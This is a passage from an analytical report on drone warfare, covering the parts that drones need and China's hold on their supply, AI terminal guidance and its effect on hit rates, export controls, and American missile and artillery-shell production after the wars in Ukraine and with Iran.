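Many of these drones avoid the requirements that the 2016 article described. Loitering munitions were one of its three difficult types, yet the Vertical Flight Society's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) lists models from makers in Ukraine, South Korea and Canada. The Ukrainian Pilum, unveiled in 2019, weighs 10 kg, carries 2 kg and has a range of 50 km, well within the roughly 100 km that Gilli and Gilli thought possible without satellites. It can't do a Global Hawk's job, but a brigade doesn't need that capability to stop vehicles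 a few kilometres away.

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, a ten-year review of a 2014 dissertation, Kreuzer similarly distinguished strategic drones, which had spread little, from tactical drones, which had spread widely and made existing forces more effective. On this reading, Gilli and Gilli were largely right about large networked systems but wrong to infer from them that drone strikes in general would not proliferate.

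Cheap drones need organisation too. The IISS (2026), a London research institute, describes a digital platform called Delta as central to Ukraine's command and control. But wealth gives less of an early advantage with these drones than it did with the Reaper. Kunertova points out in a paper for King's College London that Western armed forces have mostly had no dedicated small-drone units, and they will find it difficult to move from a single costly aircraft to thousands of small ones.

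### The contest between hiding and finding

Azerbaijan's victory in 2020 persuaded many commentators that drones had revolutionised war. Calcara, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues disputed this in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). They acknowledged that drones had succeeded in conventional wars where some sceptics had expected them to fail, and set out to explain why.

Their explanation begins with the accuracy of modern weapons. Since the 1960s, forces have usually been able to hit an aircraft or a radar once they have found it, so each side tries to find the other while staying hidden. An aircraft stands out against the sky and can survive little damage. A radar searches by sending out signals, which reveal its position. The side with the better combination of sensors, jamming, decoys, tactics and trained crews wins this contest, and drones are only one part of the mix.

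Calcara and colleagues tested whether drones were revolutionary in themselves by looking at wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, the region Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over. If they were, drones should get through air defences, help weaker sides catch up with stronger ones and make close combat unnecessary.

In mid-2019, Turkey gave the Libyan government in Tripoli 12 TB2 drones. The opposing Libyan National Army shot them down within months using Russian-made air defences. The balance changed only after Turkey sent anti-aircraft missiles, jamming equipment and skilled personnel that November. The jammers blinded the opposing air defences, drone strikes resumed and the siege of Tripoli eventually ended. Even so, the Tripoli government lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020.

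The advantage also proved fragile in Syria. During the fighting around Idlib in early 2020, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed Syrian air defences and attacked with drones and artillery. When Syrian troops stopped using mobile phones and sent messages on paper, Turkish sensors could no longer detect them easily.

In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan turned old An-2 light aircraft into remotely piloted decoys. Armenian crews revealed their radars' positions by switching them on to track the decoys, and Azerbaijan then attacked the radars with loitering munitions and missiles that home in on radar signals. Its drones destroyed around 60 air-defence systems in the war's opening phase, while Armenia shot down only two TB2s in the whole war. But Azerbaijan was already the stronger side, with a defence budget of $2.2 billion against Armenia's $638 million, and it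 still needed soldiers to take ground. In the decisive battle, for the city of Shusha, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines, then fought at close range in fog that kept the drones from helping.

These cases are good evidence that drones alone don't rescue a weak army, but much weaker evidence that only great powers have the industry needed for effective drone warfare. Azerbaijan is not a great power and lacked the industry that Gilli and Gilli had thought necessary, yet it won a regional war with imported drones and help from Turkey, a middle-sized power. The study also concentrates on drones weighing more than 600 kg, and it relies partly on news reports and open-source assessments because the wars were recent.

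### The argument after Ukraine

Later writers disagree about whether small drones changed warfare. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that they did, because cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers undermine the old principle of concentrating forces. Calcara and colleagues (2022) had expected the contest between hiding and finding to make war more demanding and more expensive. That contest continued in Ukraine, but small drones made it much cheaper to find and hit exposed troops, so the 2022 article is more convincing about the contest than about the cost of taking part.

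Sceptics reply that this has not decided the war. War Room, a US Army War College publication, observes that Ukraine's growing drone production brought no decisive strategic advantage, partly because Russia built up its own drone arsenal. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Amos Fox, who calls drones strategically irrelevant in long land campaigns because they can't take or hold territory. That objection is stronger against an attacker's drones than a defender's. A defender's drones can help deny an invader victory without capturing anything if they inflict more losses on each advance than the invader can bear.

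### When a cheaper design gets past a filter

An industrial filter applies to a particular way of doing a military job, so a different design can sometimes avoid it. Watching a whole country from high altitude still takes satellites, large ground crews and expensive aircraft. Hitting a truck 20 km away once took artillery or aircraft, but a small drone can now often do it. So a claim that some requirement shuts an AI holder out of a kind of warfare is incomplete until someone has looked for a cheaper design that does enough of the job, and AI should make that search faster.

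How capable a drone needs to be depends on the enemy. The TB2 worked against poorly equipped Kurdish forces but failed in Libya until Turkey added jammers and missiles. Better enemy defences can bring back requirements that a cheap design had avoided.

Stronger powers can also copy the design. Balloons to Drones' *The Shahed Lesson* describes major powers looking to one-way attack drones as the cost of jets and missiles rises, which reverses the usual pattern of weak states imitating strong ones. Copying returns the advantage to the side with more factories, as it does with AI-driven savings in production. A weaker country therefore gains most if it can win or force a settlement before stronger powers copy its design.

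Russia had no such shortcut with electricity, because its army needed telephones, radios, trained signallers and replacement transformers all at once, and no single device could replace them. Filters are most likely to hold for tasks like this, where a force needs many different things together and keeps using them up. A long war against the United States or China is the clearest example. Stopping an armoured column at a border, by contrast, may take only one cheap weapon and a reliable supply of its parts.

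## Drones and the parts they are made of

Cheap battery-powered drones now cause the overwhelming majority of casualties in Ukraine, according to Krejsa and Benich (2026), in *War*. Most of the drones both sides build are *first-person-view (FPV) drones*, small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera and often crashes into the target. Assembling one requires little industrial capacity. In 2025, American cavalry scouts in Germany learned to solder and build similar drones in a three-week course. The parts are much harder to make, and most of the world buys many of them from China.

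### Inside a small attack drone

A typical FPV drone has four propellers. In 2022 Ukrainian units mostly flew models with 7-inch propellers, but they have since moved to 9- and 10-inch models, which carry more and fly further, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025).

Each propeller has its own motor, in which current through copper coils pushes against permanent magnets. The strongest magnets contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and makers add small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, to keep the magnets strong when hot. Supply is most concentrated in magnets. *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, says that China made more than 85% of magnets before 2020 and that the position has not improved much since. China also refines more than 90% of the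 world's rare earths, including ore mined elsewhere, so a new mine in another country doesn't by itself end the dependence on China. A designer could use weaker magnets, but the motors would be heavier and the drone would carry less.

A drone's battery is a pack of lithium cells, which are simple to join together but take a large specialised plant to make. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the United States still lacks high-volume cell production without CATL, the leading Chinese battery maker.

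The flight controller is a small circuit board that reads motion sensors many times a second and adjusts the four motors to keep the drone steady. Of a drone's parts, it offers the most encouraging prospects for replacing Chinese supply. The Pentagon stopped buying drones with Chinese flight controllers and software in 2020, and by June 2026 War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) counted 17 American companies producing replacements. The count relies on the companies' own statements about their supply chains and does not measure how many boards they can make. The boards also use cheap, older types of chip, and according to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), China is on course to control the world market for those chips. When Pentagon-recognised assessors took apart drones whose makers wanted government approval, they found counterfeit parts and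 chips of unknown origin whose markings or data had been erased.

A radio sends the camera's pictures to the pilot and brings commands back. Jamming can break this link, so a growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable instead. Some drones also carry a satellite-navigation receiver, another part for which American makers have too few suppliers outside China. The assessors found that the pilot's goggles and other ground equipment often came from China too.

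The AI module is the exception to China's dominance in drone parts. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explained that it is usually a chip with software on it, sometimes with its own camera, that a maker attaches to an ordinary FPV drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies one for $300. The United States and its allies dominate the advanced chips that such modules can use, including Nvidia's Jetson line. But Russia buys Jetson hardware through unofficial traders, and investigators have found it in both Russian and Ukrainian drones.

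That leaves the warhead, which may be improvised. Its explosive comes from the same chemical industry that fills shells and missiles.

### How many drones each country makes

In July 2026 Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's main programme for buying small attack drones, said American output was a fraction of Ukraine's. Metz expected Ukraine to make six to seven million FPV attack drones that year, or about 500,000 a month, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026). The American programme will have ordered just under 200,000 by February 2027, which is about 12 days of Ukrainian production at that rate.

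Air Chief Marshal Johnny Stringer, a NATO deputy commander, expected Ukraine to build more than five million drones in 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how*). War on the Rocks cites a Ukrainian target of more than seven million one-way attack drones. Both figures are well above the nearly two million drones Ukraine built in 2024.

Deliveries to the Pentagon have lagged behind orders. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that the programme's public tracker showed 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order as delivered on 25 August. Ukraine makes more than 13,440 drones in a day at the rate Metz gives.

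| Country | Latest figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 6–7 million in 2026 | Expected output of small FPV attack drones | Reuters |
| Ukraine | Over 5 million in 2026 | Expected output of drones | Novelly |
| Russia | Millions a year | Uncrewed vehicles of every kind, mostly FPV drones | Steckler |
| United States | Just under 200,000 by February 2027 | Total orders under one Pentagon programme | Reuters |
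| United States | 13,440 by 25 August 2026 | Deliveries from that programme's first round | Roblin |
| China | Over 80% of the world market | Share of commercial drones, not a number of aircraft | Steckler |
| Turkey | 65% of 69 sales since 2018 | Export deals for armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States | CNAS |

Comparable totals for China, Iran and Turkey are hard to establish. A drone count would also mean something different for Iran and Turkey, which are best known for larger aircraft. An air force expects to fly a Bayraktar TB2 many times, while an FPV drone may last a few minutes.

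The American figures understate what the country makes, since they cover a single programme. Perennial Autonomy, one of the companies in it, has a separate $500 million contract for attack drones and interceptors that shoot down other drones. Counting such contracts would not come close to closing a gap of millions of drones. The Pentagon is also far from its own goal, since the US Army's SkyFoundry project aims to make and buy "millions" of drones within two or three years.

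### Why a poorer country builds more

Ukraine, a middle-income country at war, can make far more small drones than the United States, which spends about $1 trillion a year on defence, because Ukraine mainly has to assemble them. This is *component dependence*, which means assembling weapons at home from parts that a foreign supplier could withhold. Ukraine and Russia both buy cheap Chinese parts in bulk, while American law keeps many of the same parts out of American weapons.

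Wages also affect costs. A Ukrainian electronics maker told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, while a similar American worker earns over $5,000. Another drone manufacturer said that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive" because of the limits on Chinese parts. That can't be right for a whole drone. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* says the Pentagon originally planned to pay $5,000 per drone at first and $2,300 later, so a hundredfold difference would mean a Ukrainian drone cost $50 or less. Roblin judges that American firms can already approach Russian and Ukrainian unit costs, and that their main problem is getting enough permitted parts.

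Krejsa and Benich explain that the batteries, motors and chips in a drone are similar to those in phones and electric cars. Companies make these parts in enormous numbers to supply hundreds of millions of consumers, which lowers the price for everyone, including armies. As a result, military capability has spread to poorer countries while the industry behind it has concentrated in China. Ukraine became a leading drone maker by drawing on that civilian industry, without having to build it first.

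It is less clear how dependent Ukraine remains on Chinese parts. Fulco (*Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*, October 2026) reported that Ukraine relied almost entirely on them in 2022 and had since drastically reduced its dependence. Kullab (*The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine’s drone arsenal?*, October 2026) still described its drone makers as highly dependent on China. Both can be true, since a motor wound in Ukraine may contain Chinese magnets, and a few missing parts can prevent a drone from being completed. Fulco found that the parts still coming from China are essential and that Ukraine would struggle to replace them at the necessary scale and cost.

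By August 2026 Ukraine had reportedly obtained an exemption from EU procurement rules so that it could buy Chinese drone parts with European money (CNA, *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build*, 2026). Ukraine's allies would presumably have preferred to pay for European parts, so the exemption is good evidence that Europe could not supply enough of them in time.

Ukraine's output shows that a country can field millions of drones without a large industrial base if it can buy the parts. China has mostly let the trade in parts continue, but an AI holder that China wanted to stop could find drone production much harder to sustain.

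### China's controls on rare earths and drone parts

China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, in April 2025. That October, it extended the controls to more elements, lithium-battery technology and some industrial diamonds. The new rules also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules do for chips. China suspended the October rules for a year after a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump.

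The suspension was due to end in November 2026. On 9 November China extended it by only two months, while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Several sets of rules now overlap:

- China still requires a licence for each export of the seven rare earths it listed in April 2025, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out.
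- Until 10 January 2027, China is not enforcing the October rules, which cover five more rare earths, some processing equipment, and some battery and graphite materials.
- Until 27 January 2027, it is also not enforcing its general ban on sending the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, three materials that chipmakers and arms makers use.
- China still bans exports of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

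The last of these rules means that the truce helps American carmakers more than American arms makers. It also means that both governments are trying to cut off the supply of Chinese parts to the Pentagon.

China has restricted drone parts as well as raw materials. CSIS's March 2025 study mentions a Chinese ban on selling key drone parts and microelectronics to Ukraine. Ukraine has kept building drones with Chinese parts, so the ban was either narrow or easy to get around. Small civilian parts are hard to control because a trader in a third country can buy motors for hobby drones and resell them. Nvidia chips have similarly reached Russia despite American controls.

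A determined cut-off could still work despite this leakage. If Ukraine's 500,000 drones a month all have four motors, its makers need two million motors a month. Smugglers might bring in enough chips for a few thousand missiles, but would find it much harder to move millions of motors if China were checking shipments and punishing sellers. Nobody has yet tested this in a major war, since China has kept selling parts that end up on both sides in Ukraine.

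A cut-off would also take time to affect the front. Krejsa and Benich argue that shortages of simple materials such as graphite and wire develop over weeks or months, so stockpiles can help. They worry more about Chinese software in batteries and navigation computers, because an attacker could use it to disable equipment in the first hours of a war. A country could prepare by replacing the software first and stockpiling motors. Six months' supply at Ukraine's rate of production would be 12 million motors, a large order that a government could still place before a war.

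### The American attempt to do without Chinese parts

The Pentagon's main response is the Drone Dominance Program, a series of competitions called Gauntlets. Military operators fly companies' drones, and the best performers get the largest orders. The program started in December 2025 with about $1 billion. The original plan was to buy roughly 340,000 drones over two years, but by September 2026 officials described the goal as more than 200,000 by 2027.

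SkyFall, a Ukrainian maker of fibre-optic drones, won the first round in early 2026 with the British company Skycutter. Their entry, a Ukrainian design, scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The tests included ease of use and speed of production. SkyFall's success suggests that wartime experience of making drones can matter more than access to American money and AI laboratories. But the round did little to test whether companies can make drones without Chinese parts. Metz said that the "overwhelming majority" of drones in it probably had Chinese motors, according to *Пентагон визнав* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Reuters interview.

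Late deliveries then showed what happens when companies have to find other parts. The Pentagon had wanted half of the first-round drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months, only three of the 11 companies had delivered everything. Roblin thinks the likely cause was a shortage of permitted motors, batteries, sensors, chips and navigation systems. Officials had expected a shortage and even wanted one, hoping that unfilled orders would persuade manufacturers to invest. Paperwork may also have contributed to the delays, since the tracker listed several companies' drones as still awaiting inspection.

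The Pentagon is tightening its rules. It divides a drone and its ground equipment into 13 areas and sets a date by which each must be free of parts from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Since August 2026, companies have had to assemble motors and battery packs outside those countries. From February 2027, magnets, motor windings, battery cells and navigation receivers must also come from elsewhere. From August 2027, an American organisation must control the flight controller's software. The early deadlines cover assembly, which companies can move quickly, and the later ones cover parts that require new factories. A revision in July 2026 made a "fully domestic" supply chain the final aim, which would eventually exclude even parts from allies.

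Separate rules cover the civilian market. In July 2026 the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator, extended exemptions from its restrictions on foreign-made drones for models on the Pentagon's approved list that have enough American content. It also asked for comments on banning imports of foreign military-grade drones for private use.

These rules will probably slow American production at first, because they shrink the supply of legal parts faster than new plants can open. Whether they succeed depends on how soon the plants arrive. Evidence from the second round, whose rules excluded Chinese motors and batteries, is fairly encouraging. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that all 11 models tested at long distance flew 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones in the first round had managed 10 km. The Pentagon plans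 to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. The largest order, for 14,000, went to Neros, a Californian company founded by racing-drone pilots in 2023, according to Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*. These results are the Pentagon's own, and they are better evidence of how the drones perform than of how many the companies can build.

All six Ukrainian companies that the Pentagon invited to the second round had formed joint ventures with American manufacturers or were about to, since this was a condition for future orders. The Ukrainian companies supply designs and combat experience, and their American partners supply factories, but the joint ventures still need a supply of motors.

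### Carmakers and a copied Iranian drone

The car industry is the obvious place to look for more factories. In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon was in early talks with General Motors, Ford and the Canadian parts maker Magna. The companies would supply drone makers with parts such as motors and sensors, not build complete drones. None had signed a deal, and profit margins were an obstacle, according to *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford* (Betz, 2026).

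The Pentagon's talks with General Motors and Ford address the shortage of drone motors, but perhaps for the wrong size of drone. *Pentagon in Talks With GM and Ford to Mass-Produce Military Drones* (Faisal, 2026) reports that General Motors was considering motors close in size to one for a riding lawn mower, which would suit a much larger aircraft than an FPV drone. A new motor plant would also need magnets, so it would shift the dependence on China from motors to magnets unless someone built magnet plants as well.

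Zhang Guoxi, a Chinese scholar writing in the state-affiliated Global Times, said the carmakers might hesitate because they need their engineers to compete in electric vehicles, may not want buyers to associate them with weapons, and can't be sure the orders will survive the 2028 election. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Scholar Says Pentagon Talks With Automakers Expose Structural Strain* (2026), which summarises the article, notes that such criticism suits Beijing's view of the competition. The concern about orders is still fair. Krejsa and Benich make a similar argument from the American side. They write that Detroit could build bombers and tanks in the Second World War because it had already sold cars to generations of families. They think the United States weakened the modern equivalent of that industrial base when Congress ended tax incentives for buying electric cars, since car buyers would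 have supported far more battery and motor plants than the Pentagon can.

A small company can sometimes move faster. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract for LUCAS (the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), a long-range attack drone that it reverse-engineered from the Iranian Shahed. American forces were using it in combat against Iran less than a year later. Steckler reports that the company may have had as few as 15 employees and no known venture capital.

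LUCAS went from contract to combat in less than a year, which is good evidence that a military can design and test a weapon quickly if it copies a simple one that already works. It is much weaker evidence about mass production, because it is still unclear how many SpektreWorks can make. It is also another case of a stronger power copying a weaker one's cheap design.

Every country except China, including the United States, currently lacks its own supply of parts for small drones. American industry has a better chance than most of building one, since it has money, a guaranteed buyer and a recent success with flight controllers. A small AI holder can either stay dependent on Chinese parts and build many drones now, or seek independence and build few for years.

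### What AI guidance adds

AI could reduce the number of drones an army needs. A pilot often loses contact with a drone just before impact, because the signal is jammed or the drone drops below the radio horizon. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and an onboard module tracks it through the camera and steers the drone for the last stretch, even if the link breaks. CSIS found that Ukrainian drones could lock on to targets from about 1 km away in combat, and from up to 2 km in the best conditions.

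The March 2025 study estimates that 10–20% of drones reach their target without this help and 70–80% with it. Taking the middle of each range, 15% and 75%, the number that arrive is simply the number launched times the rate. Suppose one side has 100,000 drones and the other has a million:

| Who has AI guidance | Arrivals from 100,000 drones | Arrivals from 1,000,000 drones | Advantage of the larger force |
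|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 15,000 | 150,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Only the smaller force | 75,000 | 150,000 | 2 to 1 |
| Both sides | 75,000 | 750,000 | 10 to 1 |

As AI models spread to both sides, the number of drones each side has matters more. Guidance offsets most of the smaller side's disadvantage only while its enemy lacks it. Once both have it, the larger side again gets ten times as many drones through, and the difference in arrivals is five times as large as when neither had guidance.

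The result does not depend much on the choice of midpoints. Guidance multiplies arrivals by 3.5 if the true rates are 20% and 70%, and by 8 if they are 10% and 80%. Even in the second case, the smaller side would still be behind, with 80,000 arrivals against 100,000, because the larger side has ten times as many drones. Once 75% of a force's drones arrive, better software can increase arrivals by at most another third. Simple multiplication suits this case better than Lanchester's square law because these drones attack ground targets and don't shoot at each other.

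Guidance also saves scarce parts. Without it, at a 15% arrival rate, an army uses about 6.7 drones, with 27 motors, for each one that arrives. With it, at 75%, the army uses 1.3 drones and about five motors. This roughly matches CSIS's finding that units with guided drones can often use one or two per target where they used to need eight or nine. The $300 guidance module also lowers the cost per arrival for any drone that costs more than $75. If an unguided drone costs c dollars, each arrival costs c/0.15 without guidance and (c + 300)/0.75 with it.

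These figures deserve some caution. CSIS based its study on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell such systems. A drone that reaches its target may not destroy it, and CSIS notes that guided drones often strike within a reasonable radius rather than at a precise point. Russia also uses decoys, smoke and covers that hide heat. Part of the gain comes from defeating jamming, which a fibre-optic cable can do without AI, so AI guidance may add less to a drone controlled by cable.

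AI has not replaced the pilots either. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day. But Ukraine still trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and according to Steckler's sources, a pilot needs about three months of training to become even minimally effective with an FPV drone.

### How long a lead in guidance lasts

An AI holder would benefit from its drone guidance software for longer if rivals found it hard to copy. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to prevent copying. CSIS found that an enemy could copy a drone's hardware within weeks but needed much longer to develop equivalent software.

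The underlying technology, however, has already spread. Ukrainian engineers build on free computer-vision software. They use small sets of images to train small models, because a cheap chip can't run a large one. A country therefore doesn't need one of the world's best AI models to guide an FPV drone, and having such a model gives only an indirect advantage, such as faster programming. Russia and Ukraine have increasingly worked on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Neros's winning drone in the American competition has a similar feature.

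Fitting the modules to millions of drones takes longer than inventing them. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of its output. An analyst quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) estimated that Ukraine wanted guidance on at least half, or about a million, of the drones it bought in 2025. At the midpoint rates, 45% of the drones in a half-guided fleet would arrive, three times the share in an unguided one. A side that equips its whole fleet a year before its enemy could gain a great deal in that year, but how fast it can do this depends on chips, cameras and assembly lines as well as software.

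For a country trying only to deny an invader victory, the number of its drones that reach their targets matters more than how that number compares with the invader's. Better invader drones would not reduce its 75,000 hits unless they killed its pilots or destroyed its stocks first. A force of 100,000 guided drones needs about 400,000 motors, less than a week's supply at Ukraine's rate. Many states could buy that many motors before a war, but replacing them during a long one would require a supplier willing to keep selling.

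## Missiles, shells and explosives

Solid rocket motors, which are casings filled with propellant, power most missiles. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, explains that these motors have no broad commercial market, so the plants that make them expand and shrink with military orders. Drone makers, by contrast, can buy motors and batteries from the civilian industries that supply phones and electric cars.

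American orders shrank after the Cold War. In 1993 the Pentagon told arms companies to merge or diversify, and the number of prime contractors, which sell finished weapons to the government, fell from 51 to 5, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. The remaining companies sized their plants for steady peacetime output because the government regarded spare capacity as waste. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that demand for rocket propellant also fell from 20 million pounds a year to 5 million, and plants stood idle.

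Few suppliers remain at any level of the munitions supply chain. Two established companies, Northrop Grumman and L3Harris, still dominate American rocket motor production. Both depend on ammonium perchlorate, a key propellant ingredient with only one US-based source, according to the data company Govini (cited in Breaking Defense, 2026). Loidolt describes a 2010s study of 35 important munitions in which 98% of the critical parts from lower-level suppliers had only one source each, so losing one supplier can halt production of every missile that uses its part.

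Adding a supplier takes more than money. Skilled workers do some assembly by hand because it requires very precise adjustment. Two federal agencies regulate rocket-motor ingredients under different rules. Deloitte, a consultancy, says a foundry that casts metal missile parts may lack the capital to automate, the workers for another shift or the cybersecurity certificate that defence contracts require.

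Newcomers can still enter the rocket-motor industry. Anduril, an American arms company, opened a plant in Mississippi in August 2025 and forecast that it would be able to make 6,000 small motors a year by the end of 2026. However, Anduril has money and a guaranteed customer, which most AI holders would lack.

### One missile from order to delivery

Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* divides the delivery time for the JASSM, a stealthy American cruise missile launched from aircraft, into three stages. For missiles in the budget for the year that began in October 2026, the Pentagon expects to take six months to negotiate and sign a contract, another 36 months to receive the first missile, and 11 more to receive the rest of the batch. The last missile would reach the Air Force in early 2031, about 53 months after the budget year began.

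The longest wait is between contract and first delivery. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* says this wait has historically been about 24 months for munitions, but has grown to 36 or more because orders have outgrown production capacity. So for roughly a year, the customer is waiting for earlier orders to clear, and deliveries to allies can lengthen this queue. Manufacturers spend the rest of the time obtaining parts and building the missile. Govini found that propellants and other energetic parts, meaning those that burn or explode, can take a year to source.

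Other missiles take about as long. The wait from contract to first delivery is 34 months for the Tomahawk, a cruise missile launched mainly from ships, and between 25 and 51 months across the main munitions that the United States used against Iran, according to CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*

Congress can add further delay before any of this starts. The Army and Navy asked for 3,203 Patriot interceptors in the 2027 budget, but in August 2026 the money for 92% of them depended on a separate spending bill that Congress might not pass, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*

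### What the war with Iran used up

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire in April ended the first phase after 39 days. The table gives CSIS's estimates for four important missiles. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an IISS analysis, includes the figures for Patriot, Tomahawk and THAAD, an interceptor that works at higher altitudes than the Patriot. Park gave the recovery dates in May.

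| Missile | Used in 39 days | Share of prewar stock | Stock back to prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 1,060–1,430 | 45–61% | Mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD | 190–290 | 53–81% | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | Over 1,000 | About a third | Late 2030 |
| JASSM | About 1,100 | About a third | Within about a year |

JASSM stocks will recover quickly because the Air Force bought nearly 500 of the missiles a year for a decade, and those orders are still arriving. By contrast, the Pentagon bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year. CSIS's progress report on the industrial base found that several critical munitions would take more than three years to deliver.

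American stockpiles are secret, so CSIS worked from budget documents, press reports and assumptions about how forces fight. JINSA (2026), an American advocacy institute, reached similar totals for Patriot and THAAD but put Tomahawk use at 850. CSIS later became less pessimistic about THAAD, estimating in July that 234 to 278 interceptors remained, a fall of about 38%, according to Army Times (2026).

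The US supply of Patriot interceptors fell further after the ceasefire collapsed in the summer. By late July, the United States had lost about 65% of its prewar stock and might have had as few as 759 of its best Patriot interceptors, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). In November, when President Trump was considering a return to war, *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) still described a few types of munitions as "critically short".

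Factories could not have kept up with this rate of use. The United States and its allies fired at least 1,700 Patriots in five weeks, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026), while the factory was making about 600 a year. That is 340 fired a week against fewer than 12 built, a ratio of about 30 to 1. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, plans to make 2,000 a year by 2030, but even that would replace only about a ninth of the missiles fired at this rate.

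The United States nevertheless had enough missiles for this war. Iran's missile launches fell by 90% after the first week, and once American forces had destroyed Iranian air defences, they could switch to cheaper bombs. A guided bomb costing less than $100,000 carries the same 1,000-pound payload as a $2.6 million JASSM, but the aircraft has to fly much closer to drop it, which would be far more dangerous against China. CSIS found no good substitute for the interceptors that stop ballistic missiles, and considered American stocks too small for a war with China even before the fighting with Iran began.

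Countries that import these weapons are in a weaker position. When the United States ran short, it moved its own THAAD deliveries ahead of its customers'. Japan may have to wait longer for 400 Tomahawks, and in 2026 Saudi Arabia was still waiting for some of the 360 THAAD interceptors it had ordered in 2017. An AI holder that relied on imported interceptors could have to wait while its supplier met its own needs first, even if the two were allies.

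### How far production rose after 2022

*Surge capacity* is how fast and how far production can rise once a war begins. The American effort to supply Ukraine gives a rare measurement of it. Loidolt, a researcher at the US National Defense University, compared four guided weapons from 2022 to 2024.

Production of the Patriot's newest interceptor more than doubled, and output of GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket, rose by 40%. Output of the Javelin anti-tank missile rose by only 14%. The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, did worst. The Pentagon signed a contract within weeks of getting the money in May 2022, but it had not bought a Stinger in 18 years. Some parts of the seeker, the sensor that finds the target, were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. Most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile had retired. The manufacturer first hoped to restart production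 in 2023, then estimated that deliveries would not begin before mid-2026 at the earliest.

Loidolt attributes the difference to what the armed forces had bought before the war. The Army had ordered more than 1,000 of the new Patriot interceptors between 2015 and 2021, and the company had begun expanding its factory in 2019. The Army and foreign buyers had ordered over 26,000 GMLRS rockets, which gave managers a reason to stockpile chips and find another motor supplier before demand surged. Money came quickly in all four cases, so the speed of funding doesn't explain the difference.

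Loidolt examined only four weapons and did not choose them at random, but the Pentagon reached a similar conclusion after a large mobilisation exercise in 1982. It found that a six-month surge would barely increase production because of long lead times for parts, scarce equipment and reliance on sole suppliers. On this evidence, surge capacity depends mostly on factories that are already running when the war starts. An AI holder with no missile industry would probably face a delay of several years, even with plenty of money and excellent designs.

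### Artillery shells

Artillery shells are much simpler than missiles, and more countries can make them in quantity. They still need forged steel bodies, explosive filling, propellant and fuzes. The available figures come from officials and intelligence services that count different things:

| Producer | Around the start of the war | Later figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14,000 a month | About 40,000 a month in 2025 | 155 mm shells |
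| European Union | 300,000 a year | 2 million a year expected by the end of 2025 | Capacity, not output |
| Russia | 400,000 in 2021 | 7 million in 2025 | Shells, mortar rounds and rockets |
| North Korea | No comparable figure | Up to 12 million by July 2025 | Deliveries to Russia, not output |

The US Army gave the American figures, and the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, gave the European ones. Estonia's foreign intelligence service made the Russian estimate. About half of its 7 million rounds were howitzer shells, the closest equivalent to the Western 155 mm. That would be about seven times the American rate of 480,000 a year. NATO officials had earlier put Russian output at about 3 million rounds a year in 2024. South Korean military intelligence calculated the North Korean figure from the number of shipping containers, assuming they all held 152 mm shells, so the true number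 is probably lower. Many of those shells also came from old stocks. China does not publish its shell output.

The United States almost tripled its shell production in about three years. It did much better than with Javelin or Stinger, but fell far short of its goal of 100,000 shells a month. Russia increased output faster by running a war economy, with military spending at 7.5% of national income in 2025, compared with 3.1% in the United States.

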